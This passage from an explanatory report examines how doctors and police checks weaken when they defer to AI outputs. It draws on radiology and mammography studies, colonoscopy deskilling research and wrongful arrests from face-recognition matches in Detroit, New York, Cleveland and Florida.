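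The researchers wrote these errors themselves, so the result has more to do with the physicians than with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that makes more mistakes than newer ones. Twenty hours of training and ample time did not prevent the physicians from following bad advice. No untrained physicians took part, so the training may still have helped. Both groups had access to the model, so the study did not test whether flawed advice is worse than none.

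### Two readings of one X-ray

Doctors can also weigh an AI's answer carefully, without deferring to it, and still combine it badly with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by asking 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various abnormalities in 324 patients who had had chest X-rays. The radiologists always had the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. One group of 33 radiologists each read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier answers.

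The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, the average gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average was flat because gains and losses canceled out. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when they gave an abnormality a very low probability and when the radiologist was unsure. They reduced accuracy when the predicted probability was in the middle of the range and when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not become less accurate with more information, so the radiologists must have been making a systematic mistake.

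To find it, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with a generalized form of Bayes' rule:

odds after seeing the AI = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The exponents b and d are the weights that the radiologist gives to the AI and to her own reading. A radiologist who reasoned perfectly would set both to 1 and use the likelihood ratio for patients whose X-rays look to her the way this patient's does. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

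Ignoring the overlap can make a good prediction harmful. In an example with assumed numbers, a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%. The AI then gives the patient a middling score. Among patients in general, a middling score is twice as common in the sick as in the healthy, because most healthy people score low. Among patients with a shadow like this one, it is only half as common in the sick, because most of the sick ones score high. The score should therefore make the radiologist less worried, but it will make her more worried if she thinks only of patients in general.

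| How the radiologist uses the AI's score | Her estimate of the chance of disease |
|---|---|
| Does not see it | 50% |
| Combines it correctly | 33% |
| Allows for the overlap but gives the score half weight (b = 0.5) | 41% |
| Ignores the overlap and gives the score full weight | 67% |
| Ignores the overlap and gives the score half weight | 59% |

A radiologist who only underweights the AI adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so seeing the score still helps her. If she ignores the overlap, she adjusts her estimate in the wrong direction. Underweighting the AI then limits the damage, and training her to trust it more would make her estimate worse.

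Because the AI and the radiologist read the same X-ray, the AI's reading cannot support her diagnosis in the way that a history of coughing or a laboratory result can. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the two sources properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. A hospital that followed this advice would remove the human check from many cases, which is hard to reconcile with a rule requiring a doctor's review.

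Radiologists can give an accurate AI too little weight on average and still follow it in many of the cases where it is wrong. The finding that they underweight AI is therefore compatible with the mammography experiments, in which they made errors by following it. The pathology experts, too, were often reluctant to abandon their first opinion. Presentation may also matter, since Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities while Dratsch's saw a single suggested rating.

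Research on automation bias has produced conflicting results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people making decisions with AI and noted that some work finds little or no automation bias. Results differed even among studies of experts working in their own field with systems that offered a single recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that poorly described tasks and too little testing with the intended users explain many of the contradictions. That is plausible, and it means that a hospital can't assume its doctors will behave like the ones in any particular experiment.

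### What happens when the tool becomes routine

Experiments usually last a few sessions, while a radiologist may use the same software for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans in one American hospital system as it introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the AI finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. The radiologist can therefore know the AI's answer before studying the scan.

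In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. In the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then leveled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have checked them less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit either explanation. The falling rejection rate can't settle the question because nobody recorded what the radiologists would have concluded without the AI. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the AI arrived, which is some evidence that the change did no great harm, but they are only a rough measure of whether radiologists were catching the AI's mistakes.

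When the AI found no clot, radiologists agreed with it 97% of the time throughout, compared with 84% when it found one. This may be sensible, since most scans could well be clear. But when the AI misses a clot, radiologists, who almost always accept its negative results, have no alert or heat map to prompt a closer look. Taib's readers did worst in the same situation.

The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over its alerts, as a sign of engagement. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with the AI on 91% of the clots it flagged. Agreement was 81% both among radiologists who engaged with only 8% of alerts and among those who engaged with 45%. The researchers suggest that the least engaged were bypassing the AI and the most engaged were scrutinizing it. A manager could not have distinguished these two groups by their agreement rates alone.

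Follow-up scans are few and hard to interpret, so they don't settle whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Only 3.8% of the patients scanned with AI came back for another scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot that the AI did not find, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the later scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

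A doctor who carefully checks every AI output still needs enough skill to recognize a mistake, and relying on AI may erode that skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centers in Poland that had introduced an AI to highlight possible polyps on the screen. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

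The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may have kept the ability to spot adenomas but lost the habit of searching for them without help. Losing the habit would affect patients in the same way as losing the skill when the doctor works without the AI.

Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials that found AI-assisted colonoscopies reveal more polyps than conventional ones. A doctor's patients can therefore be better off even as she becomes worse at working alone, as long as the AI is running and works well. The loss of skill matters most when the AI fails, which is when the doctor's check is supposed to help. In the copying model, this loss lowers the quality of the judgments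 a reviewer makes without copying, so even a reviewer who never copied would catch fewer errors.

### Better results with a weaker check

In several other experiments, doctors improved with AI or resisted its mistakes. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI has marked the cancer but risks missing a cancer elsewhere, which helps reconcile the finding with Taib's. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study, published in the same journal a week after Taib's, in which AI brought general radiologists' detection rates closer to those of breast specialists.

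Doctors also defer to other doctors. Screening programs in many countries have two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second often knows what the first decided. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports an experiment in which four radiologists acted as second readers after either an AI or a human colleague. Their odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI went first, and this AI was a somewhat worse first reader than the radiologists it replaced. The experiment suggests that AI-assisted doctors should be compared with actual human double reading, which has some of the same weakness, rather than with two fully independent readers.

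The best evidence on patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest and could also see the AI's results. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the trial's final report in *The Lancet*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI support was not appreciably worse, which was its aim. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. An earlier analysis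 found that it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

These are strong results for AI-supported screening, and they matter more to patients than a drop in accuracy on a set of chosen errors. But MASAI tested the whole screening system and did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. They could have caught few. If the AI gave a low score to a woman who had cancer, one radiologist read her mammogram instead of two, and that radiologist could see the score.

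A screening program can find more cancers with AI even as its radiologists become a weaker check on the AI. Suppose, again with assumed numbers, that 1,000 women in the program have cancer and that radiologists working alone find 750 of the cancers. The program then introduces an AI that marks 800 of them. The radiologists accept 95% of these correct marks, which gives 760 cancers. Of the 200 that the AI misses, they would have found 70% on their own but now find only 40%, or 80 cancers, which brings the total to 840.

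With the AI, the program finds 90 more cancers than before, but the radiologists miss 60 that they would have caught if the AI had not influenced them. The gain comes from the AI's own accuracy, and the radiologists' check contributes less than it could.

The weakness of the check shows if the AI gets worse. Suppose that a new X-ray machine produces slightly different images and the AI now marks only 600 of the 1,000 cancers. If the radiologists behave as before, they accept 570 of those and find 160 of the 400 that the AI misses. The total falls to 730, below the 750 they found without AI. If they had still found 70% of the missed cancers, as they would unaided, the total would have been 850, higher than before the machine changed.

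*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but with slightly more false alarms. When the researchers then ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they had to recalibrate the threshold at which it flags a mammogram because the data had shifted. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on Taib's study, warns that experienced colleagues who are used to an AI performing well may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine changes its performance. She recommends, in a passage Hall quotes, that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, which would reveal a decline even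 if the radiologists had missed it.

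## How a face match shapes the evidence meant to confirm it

Detectives who have only a blurry still from a video rarely have a test that could settle who the person in it is. After a face search, they often ask an analyst, then a colleague, then a witness to judge the same resemblance between the suspect and the image.

### From a video still to an arrest warrant

*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), written for a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Detroit, explains how a face recognition search works. The software finds the face in the probe image and converts it into a template, a mathematical description of its features. It compares this template with those of all the photos in the database and gives each comparison a similarity score. The photos with the highest scores form the candidate list. Each algorithm has its own scale, and a score is not the probability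 that two photos show the same person.

According to NPL (2025), a test report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, who appears on the list depends on how many candidates the system is set to return and on a threshold, the lowest score that qualifies. If the culprit's photo is not in the database, an accurate system should return nobody, because no stranger should score high enough to qualify. But some agencies search without a threshold, as the Michigan State Police seem to have done in 2019, when each of their two algorithms returned either 243 candidates or none. Such a search can return a full list of wrong candidates when the person isn't in the database.

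The rest of the process depends on people, and each of them starts from what someone else has already decided.

| Who acts | What they already know | How an earlier error carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who searches the candidate list | The software ranked these faces as the most similar | If the culprit is absent, the only right answer is to choose nobody |
| Colleague who reviews the choice | Which face the analyst chose | The colleague sees the same resemblance in the same poor image |
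| Detective who receives the lead report | One person's name and photo | The investigation concentrates on that person |
| Witness who views the photo lineup | Police probably have a suspect | An innocent lookalike resembles the culprit more than the fillers do |
| Prosecutor and judge who consider the warrant | A witness has identified the suspect | The identification looks like separate support for the match |

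Any of these people can stop the process. The analyst can report that no candidate matches, and the witness can reject all six photos. But people near the end see less of the uncertainty than people near the start. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) points out that an investigator typically receives a lead without seeing the dozens or hundreds of other candidates, many of whom may look just as much like the culprit.

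### Why a large database produces convincing lookalikes

Suppose that one person in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a witness. A collection of 500 photos would almost certainly contain nobody like that. A database of 250,000 people, about the size of the one in St. Louis, would contain two or three, and one of 5 million about 50. The true rate may differ, and real databases often hold several photos of the same person, but the number of lookalikes grows with the number of people in the database. The software finds these people and puts them near the top of the list.

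The 50 lookalikes are in the database whether or not the culprit is. If he is there and the probe image is good, they do little harm, because his own photo will usually outscore theirs. King cites US government tests in which the best algorithms reached 99.99% accuracy on a database of 12 million mugshots under ideal conditions. If the culprit isn't in the database, one of the lookalikes ranks first.

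A poor probe image can have a similar effect. As the resolution falls, the score of the true match drops toward the scores of strangers. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with computer-generated faces, found that the software missed the right person more often as image quality got worse, while false matches were most common near the original quality. Blurry images are still risky when a system always returns a list, because a stranger takes the missed culprit's place and the failed search looks much like a successful one.

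The number of lookalikes also depends on the culprit's demographic group. In the government tests, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the example above, a tenfold difference would mean 500 lookalikes instead of 50. King's research also found higher false positive rates for African Americans. These differences are shrinking as the algorithms improve, according to a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

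Large databases also make it hard to put together a fair lineup. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that good fillers protect an innocent suspect by drawing some mistaken choices away from him. But after a face search, the suspect is one of the closest matches among perhaps millions of faces, while an officer picks the fillers by hand from a much smaller collection.

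James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, estimated in 2020 that facial recognition software would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone. This was a rough guess, and an analyst who rejects weak candidates should do better. But if only 4% of leads were right, even a lineup identification with a likelihood ratio of 12 would raise the chance of guilt to one in three.

### Porcha Woodruff's arrest

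In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. She sued the investigating officer, LaShauntia Oliver. The *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) in that case, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, traces each step of the investigation.

On January 29, a man reported that someone had taken his car at gunpoint. He had spent part of the day with a woman he did not know, and the robber came from the vehicle she got into when he dropped her off. He described the woman as Black, slim and about 5 feet 4 inches tall, with long brown and blond hair. The next day a woman returned his stolen phone to a gas station. Oliver watched the station's surveillance video, decided this woman fit the description and sent images of her to the department's Crime Intelligence Unit.

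The image used in the search was not high-definition, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. According to the ACLU, the database consisted of arrest photos and had held more than five million of them several years earlier. Nobody knows whether it included a photo of the woman in the video. The search returned 73 candidates, and an analyst chose Woodruff. One colleague reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The officer's lawyers said that the analyst and the colleague had FBI training in comparing faces, but the judge found no evidence in the record of how the analyst chose Woodruff from the 73 candidates.

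On February 3, police showed the victim a lineup that included Woodruff. A detective other than Oliver had chosen the photos and used a 2015 mug shot of Woodruff instead of the 2019 photo the search had returned. The victim picked Woodruff and explained that he had seen the woman in person for "multiple hours". Oliver asked whether he was sure, and he said yes. Oliver requested a warrant the next day. A police captain approved the request, a prosecutor authorized it and a magistrate signed the warrant.

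Officers arrested Woodruff on February 16, when she was eight months pregnant. As soon as Oliver saw her, she realized that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video. Oliver told a superior, who had her question Woodruff anyway. Oliver then tried to reach the prosecutor's office to have the warrant dismissed. Woodruff had contractions in custody and went to the hospital after her release that evening. The court dismissed the charges on March 7. The judge in Woodruff's lawsuit later ruled for Oliver without deciding whether the face search had tainted the lineup.

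Seven people besides Oliver had approved either the choice of Woodruff or the request to arrest her, but none of them supplied independent evidence. They were the analyst, his colleague, the manager, the victim, the captain, the prosecutor and the magistrate.

The software had produced only a list, so the analyst's choice was part of the match. His colleague and the manager presumably looked at the same two photos, and they knew which woman he had chosen. They could have caught a careless choice, such as a candidate with a plainly different nose, but they were much less likely to notice if he had chosen an innocent woman who looked like the one in the video. The captain, the prosecutor and the magistrate could judge whether Oliver's evidence justified an arrest, but they had no new evidence about who the woman in the video was.

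Only the victim had his own source of information, his memory. But as in Gatlin's case, the police were asking him to judge a resemblance, and the software had already selected the suspect because of that resemblance.

Police had one lead that did not come from the face search. On February 2, the day before the lineup, the victim told Oliver that the woman's name was Trinidad. Officers found the stolen car the same day and arrested its driver. When they showed him an image of the woman, he also called her Trinidad and said she was a Facebook friend. Unless police had suggested the name to him, two people had independently given the same name, and it was not Porcha Woodruff's. Police could have checked whether Trinidad was an alias by looking through the driver's Facebook friends. According to the ACLU, the warrant request tied Woodruff to the crime only through the face search and the lineup.

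Oliver also had some evidence against the match. Before requesting the warrant, she read Woodruff's criminal history, which recorded a tattoo on Woodruff's upper right arm, and she had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. The judge accepted that there could be innocent explanations, such as a tattoo that was small, faded or out of view. The tattoo was in fact a large rose, and a detective who doubted the match would have had good reason to find that out.

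### Robert Williams and the missing eyewitness

Detroit police had made a similar mistake three years earlier. In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store, and a security firm gave the police stills from the surveillance video. The Michigan State Police searched about 49 million photos with two algorithms, which returned lists totaling 486 candidates. An expired driver's license photo of Robert Williams was ninth on one list, and no photo of him was on the other. His current license photo was also in the database, but neither algorithm returned it.

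This was some evidence against a match, though not much. King thinks the algorithm that missed Williams was too old to handle such a poor image. He estimates that the culprit's eyes were only 17 to 20 pixels apart in the probe image, compared with an average of 113 in a government test set of mugshots. The analyst rated the image as poor and recorded eight features, including the hairline, eyebrows and jawline, as obstructed or not visible, but she still chose Williams. A supervisor received the two photos at noon and approved her choice four minutes later.

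The woman who then viewed the lineup worked for the store's security contractor and had not seen the theft, only the same video the police had watched. A detective had told her about the face match, she had a still from the video in view, and she took seven minutes to pick Williams (Kovera, 2023, *Expert Report of Dr. Margaret Bull Kovera*). In the studies Kovera cites, the cutoff that best separated quick, usually accurate identifications from slow, less accurate ones was never more than 36 seconds.

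She was comparing photos, much as the software and the analyst had done, and people do this badly. In one of Kovera's examples, participants tried to find a person standing in front of them in an array of ten photos. When his photo was not there, 38% picked someone else. Witnesses make more mistakes when they are told that police have found someone. In another study, researchers staged an act of vandalism and then showed witnesses a lineup without the vandal. When the instructions implied that he was present, 78% picked an innocent person, compared with 33% when the instructions said that he might not be.

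The victim in Woodruff's case at least remembered the woman, while the contractor knew nothing about the thief that wasn't in the video. Williams's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) lists evidence that could have been independent but that police did not collect: statements from people who had been in the store, fingerprints, and DNA. It also says Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. Police arrested him in January 2020, and the detective concluded four days later that he was not the man in the video.

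### How well people check a candidate list

Experiments help show whether the Detroit analysts were unusually careless. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested Australian Passport Office staff on a version of their daily work. Each participant saw a passport photo and eight candidates that commercial software had picked from a database of more than a million. Half the lists included an earlier photo of the same person. Participants had up to 18 seconds to find the match or say there was none.

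The 24 passport officers, who checked such lists as part of their jobs, gave the right answer 48.1% of the time, and the 48 untrained participants did so 47.6% of the time. Someone who always answered that the person was absent would have been right 50% of the time. Passport photos are far clearer than most images from surveillance cameras.

Seven specialist examiners did much better, scoring 69.1%. They missed as many true matches as everyone else but were less likely to pick the wrong person, which matters more when the culprit may not be on the list. Seven people are too few to show whether training, practice or natural ability made the difference, and length of service did not predict accuracy in either group of staff. Passport officers struggle even without a candidate list. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photos with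 the people carrying them and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photos.

Participants in the candidate list experiment made more errors than people in earlier studies, even when the right person was absent. White and colleagues suggest this may be because the faces an algorithm picks from a huge database are easier to confuse than those researchers pick from a small one. A better algorithm could therefore make the analyst's job harder when the culprit is absent, because it would find closer lookalikes.

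These participants made their choices without hearing anyone else's opinion, whereas the analyst's colleague in the Woodruff case had already heard one. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied this situation by asking volunteers to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw the pairs alone, and others saw each pair with a label presented as the decision of a computer or another person. Every pair was labeled "same person" for some volunteers and "different people" for others, so the labels did not indicate the right answer. The results cover the 343 volunteers who passed a screening question.

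| Label on the pair | Wrongly matched two different people | Correctly matched two photos of one person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The "same person" label mostly added false matches. It reduced the likelihood ratio of a volunteer's approval from about 3.7 to 2.9, which is roughly what the copying model predicts for a reviewer who copies 7% of the time. The effect is modest, and the comparison with unlabeled pairs is imprecise. Even without a label, an approval was fairly weak evidence, because volunteers wrongly matched almost one in five pairs of different people. Hiding the first analyst's choice from the second would help, but difficult comparisons would still be difficult.

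Labels from a human influenced volunteers as much as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than said they distrusted a computer's. A colleague's choice, like the software's, can therefore sway a reviewer.

Howard and colleagues found that volunteers with labels could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones about as well as those without, but the label "same person" made them require less resemblance before calling two faces a match. Fysh and Bindemann, who reported a similar effect in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* in 2018, thought that labels might distract people from the faces, but Howard and colleagues' finding is closer to anchoring than to inattention.

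Trained fingerprint examiners are also open to influence. Their software ranks possible matches much as a face search does. In 2012, Dror and colleagues shuffled the rankings before giving the lists to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one. In an earlier study, Dror and Charlton gave examiners prints they had already judged, along with a false story that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments.

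Stewart and Kukucka draw on both studies in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, which reports the experiment where random confidence scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom participants identified. They took the probe images from real surveillance cameras and found the similar-looking candidates through reverse image searches.

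Random biographical details affected whom participants chose. Of the 84 who identified someone in that task, about half picked the man with supposed convictions for similar crimes, 26.2% picked a man who had supposedly been in prison when the crime took place, and 22.6% picked a supposed Coast Guard veteran. Participants picked the prisoner slightly more often than the veteran, even though the prisoner could not have committed the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed that he had been in prison but not when. The details had a smaller effect on perceived similarity, with average ratings of 3.53, 3.22 and 3.14, and the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance.

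The effects could be stronger or weaker in a real search. The experiment used only three candidates, who did not look very much like the culprits, while police software can return hundreds of closer lookalikes. Most participants also failed an attention check, and inattention tends to hide an effect. On the other hand, professional examiners tend to be more cautious about declaring a match. The culprit was never among the candidates, so the experiment cannot show how the same information would affect searches that return the culprit.

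Participants could answer that none of the candidates was the culprit, which was always correct. Only 25% did so in the task with scores and 44% in the task with biographical details. This reluctance to reject every candidate could still produce a false lead even if an analyst completely ignores scores and criminal records.

### When a witness adds real information

The victim in Woodruff's case had spent hours with the woman, which gave him information that no algorithm has, so it seems harsh to treat his identification as little more than a repetition of the software's match. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* notes that people who have had longer to study a face are more likely to identify it correctly in a lineup. Kovera reports that people match photos of someone familiar correctly about 90% of the time but can do no better than chance with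 strangers. If the victim's own cousin had robbed him, his identification of her would have been strong evidence however the police had found her photo.

A few hours with a stranger fall somewhere between these cases. Results for six-person lineups vary widely, but accuracy averages around 50%, according to *Testing a potential alternative to traditional identification procedures*. After a face search, a witness has to remember the culprit's face well enough to reject someone who looks very much like the culprit. Even if she always recognized the right person, her identification would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 if she also picked innocent lookalikes 40% of the time.

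A witness's identification is more reliable if the witness was sober and attentive, if the lineup fillers resemble the culprit about as closely as the suspect does, and if nobody has told the witness that the police have found someone. The victim in Detroit had been drinking, though much less than the woman he was with, and had passed out. He suspected that she had drugged him. The ACLU argues that the fillers looked much less like the woman in the video than Woodruff did. Under these conditions, the hours he had spent with the woman protected less against a mistake than his explanation suggested.

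A witness who has spent hours with someone knows things that a face search does not select for, such as height, build, voice, tattoos and what the person talked about. An innocent lookalike is not especially likely to share these, so they are a much better test of a match than another look at the face. The police can use them by recording a full description before the search and then comparing it with the suspect.

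Woodruff was about 31 weeks pregnant on the day of the carjacking. The victim had described a slim woman and had not mentioned a pregnancy. His description was therefore evidence against the match, but a mug shot from 2015 could not show that Woodruff was pregnant. The lineup tested his memory of the woman's face, the same feature the software had used to select Woodruff. Oliver did not compare the rest of the description with Woodruff herself until after the arrest, when she immediately saw the mistake.

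## When police skip the check, and how courts respond

Detroit police at least showed Porcha Woodruff's photo to a witness before arresting her. Other departments have gone straight from a face match to an arrest. Asking a witness can add a signed identification to a file that would otherwise contain only a search result, but it may not make the suspect much safer. In the earlier lineup example, an identification by a witness who might easily pick a lookalike raised the chance of guilt from 40% to only 50%.

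A supervisor can spot a missing check because the file has no second source. A contaminated check is harder to spot because the file has one, so the supervisor has to ask how the police got it.

### Arrests without independent evidence

In a January 2025 investigation, The Washington Post could study only 23 police departments because few keep detailed records of their facial recognition searches. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

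These figures show that the practice is widespread but not how often it happens. A department that skipped the check once in 500 arrests counts the same as one that skipped it every time. The 23 departments aren't a random sample, and those that keep good records may be more careful than the rest. Some officers may also have had evidence that they didn't write down.

The Post also examined eight known wrongful arrests and found that police could probably have ruled out most of the suspects through basic steps, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. By June 2026 there were 15 publicly known cases in the United States, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), which lawyers filed for Robert Dillon. Nijeer Parks, another of the 15, spent ten days in jail in New Jersey after an officer confirmed the match by looking at the photos. Parks had been miles from the crime and had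 an alibi that police could have verified.

In more than half of the 15 cases, police did hold a photo lineup, and the witness picked the software's wrong candidate. Such contaminated checks are common among the known mistakes, but they may be less common among arrests in general, because a case with a witness identification probably gets further and attracts more attention than a case with only a software match.

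A case may go ahead even when the person arrested is much taller than the person police wanted. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face search in a public lewdness investigation. In The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, Williams says he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody. His lawyer says prosecutors continued the case even after the defense told them it had evidence he was nowhere near the scene.

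### What the judge sees

To get a warrant, an officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the evidence, and a judge decides whether it establishes probable cause. The suspect and his lawyer take no part. The judge usually sees neither the probe image nor the candidate list. She could insist that a match be corroborated, but if the affidavit doesn't mention a face search, she has no reason to ask about one.

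A murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, depends on an affidavit of this kind. Calabrese (2025) recounts the investigation in *State v. Tolbert*, an opinion for the state's Eighth District Court of Appeals. In February 2024, street cameras recorded a man in dark Adidas clothes shooting another man twice. Minutes later the shooter returned in different pants, seemed to look for something on the ground, and ran toward an apartment building at 403 East 152nd Street. Six days after the shooting, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with the same build, hairstyle, clothing and walk go from that area to a store.

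The detectives sent stills from the store's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, an office that runs searches for local police. The center used software from Clearview AI and gave the detectives the name Qeyeon Tolbert. They learned that he was on parole and that his address was Apartment 1 at 403 East 152nd Street.

In the affidavit, a detective wrote that police had "received an identification" through the Fusion Center, but he did not mention face recognition. In a brief supporting Tolbert, the ACLU and other groups point out that the search had returned at least eight photos of several people and that the Fusion Center had called Tolbert only a "likely match" in its email. The search report also included a disclaimer with instructions for investigators to verify any identification independently. A judge signed the warrant, and officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas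 jumpsuit in the apartment. Tolbert now faces murder charges.

In January 2025 the trial judge ruled that prosecutors could not use this evidence. He compared the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant, whose reliability a judge would want to know about before trusting him. The appeals court reversed that September because the trial judge had not determined whether the detective misled the issuing judge knowingly or recklessly, or whether the affidavit would still establish probable cause without the misleading part. The trial court later excluded the evidence again, and prosecutors appealed again. That appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026).

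The parole address seems to independently confirm the match, although the ACLU argues that the affidavit contained no such confirmation. An innocent lookalike could live anywhere, so he would be very unlikely to live in the building the gunman had run toward. Suppose that all eight photos showed different people from the Cleveland area, and that one adult in 20,000 there lived in that building. If all eight were innocent, the chance that at least one lived there would be about 1 in 2,500. The address would therefore be strong evidence even if the Fusion Center had looked up every candidate's address before choosing Tolbert.

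Tolbert's lawyers dispute the facts behind this coincidence. They argue that a state police database report did not list the apartment as his parole address, and that video from the night of the shooting shows the man entering and leaving a different building on the street. If either point is right, the address is much weaker evidence. A judge who knew the "identification" was a face match would have had more reason to examine the address closely.

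The detective also left out of the affidavit a fact that would have helped him. The building has several apartments, so police had to link the suspect to Apartment 1. According to a police report dated the day of the search, the front entrance the suspect had used opens directly into that apartment. The affidavit mentions only that he used the front entrance. Courts generally judge a warrant by what the affidavit contains, so police can have independent evidence and still lose the benefit of it.

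### A check that came back negative

In Dillon's case, the police allegedly carried out a useful check but did not tell the judge the result. In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. According to the complaint, police photographed the surveillance video on a computer screen, and a sergeant at the sheriff's office ran the photos through a face search. He reported that Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, was a "93% match". The officer in charge, Scott O'Connell, copied the phrase into his warrant application, although a similarity score is not a probability.

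O'Connell called Dillon, who denied any involvement and said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway. Dillon also said he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The following month O'Connell requested data from automated license plate readers for Dillon's two vehicles. The readers had not recorded either vehicle in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach, on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

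Dillon alleges that O'Connell mentioned neither the phone call nor the license plate search in his application. These remain allegations, which Dillon's lawyers repeated in substance in a *First Amended Complaint* in July 2026. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges that October.

The plate data did not prove that Dillon was innocent, because he could have taken another car or a road without readers. Suppose the readers would have caught one of his vehicles 70% of the time if he had made the trip. A blank result would then appear 30% of the time if he was guilty and almost always if he was innocent, a likelihood ratio of about 0.3. That would lower a 50% chance of guilt to about 23%. Plate readers also don't depend on what Dillon looks like, so they tested the match more independently than a lineup would.

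Police did hold a lineup for the restaurant's manager. She had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she had seen him in the restaurant several times before and called him a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Since people recognize familiar faces much better than unfamiliar ones, she might seem a better witness than the man who had spent a few hours with the woman in the Woodruff case.

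However, a regular customer was very unlikely to live 300 miles away, so the familiarity that made her identification credible also suggested that the suspect was not Dillon. According to the complaint, O'Connell told the judge about the identification but left out her description of the man as a regular and the distance to Dillon's home. He also wrote that she had picked "the same subject" as the face search, as if the two results supported each other. Police never showed the girl any photos.

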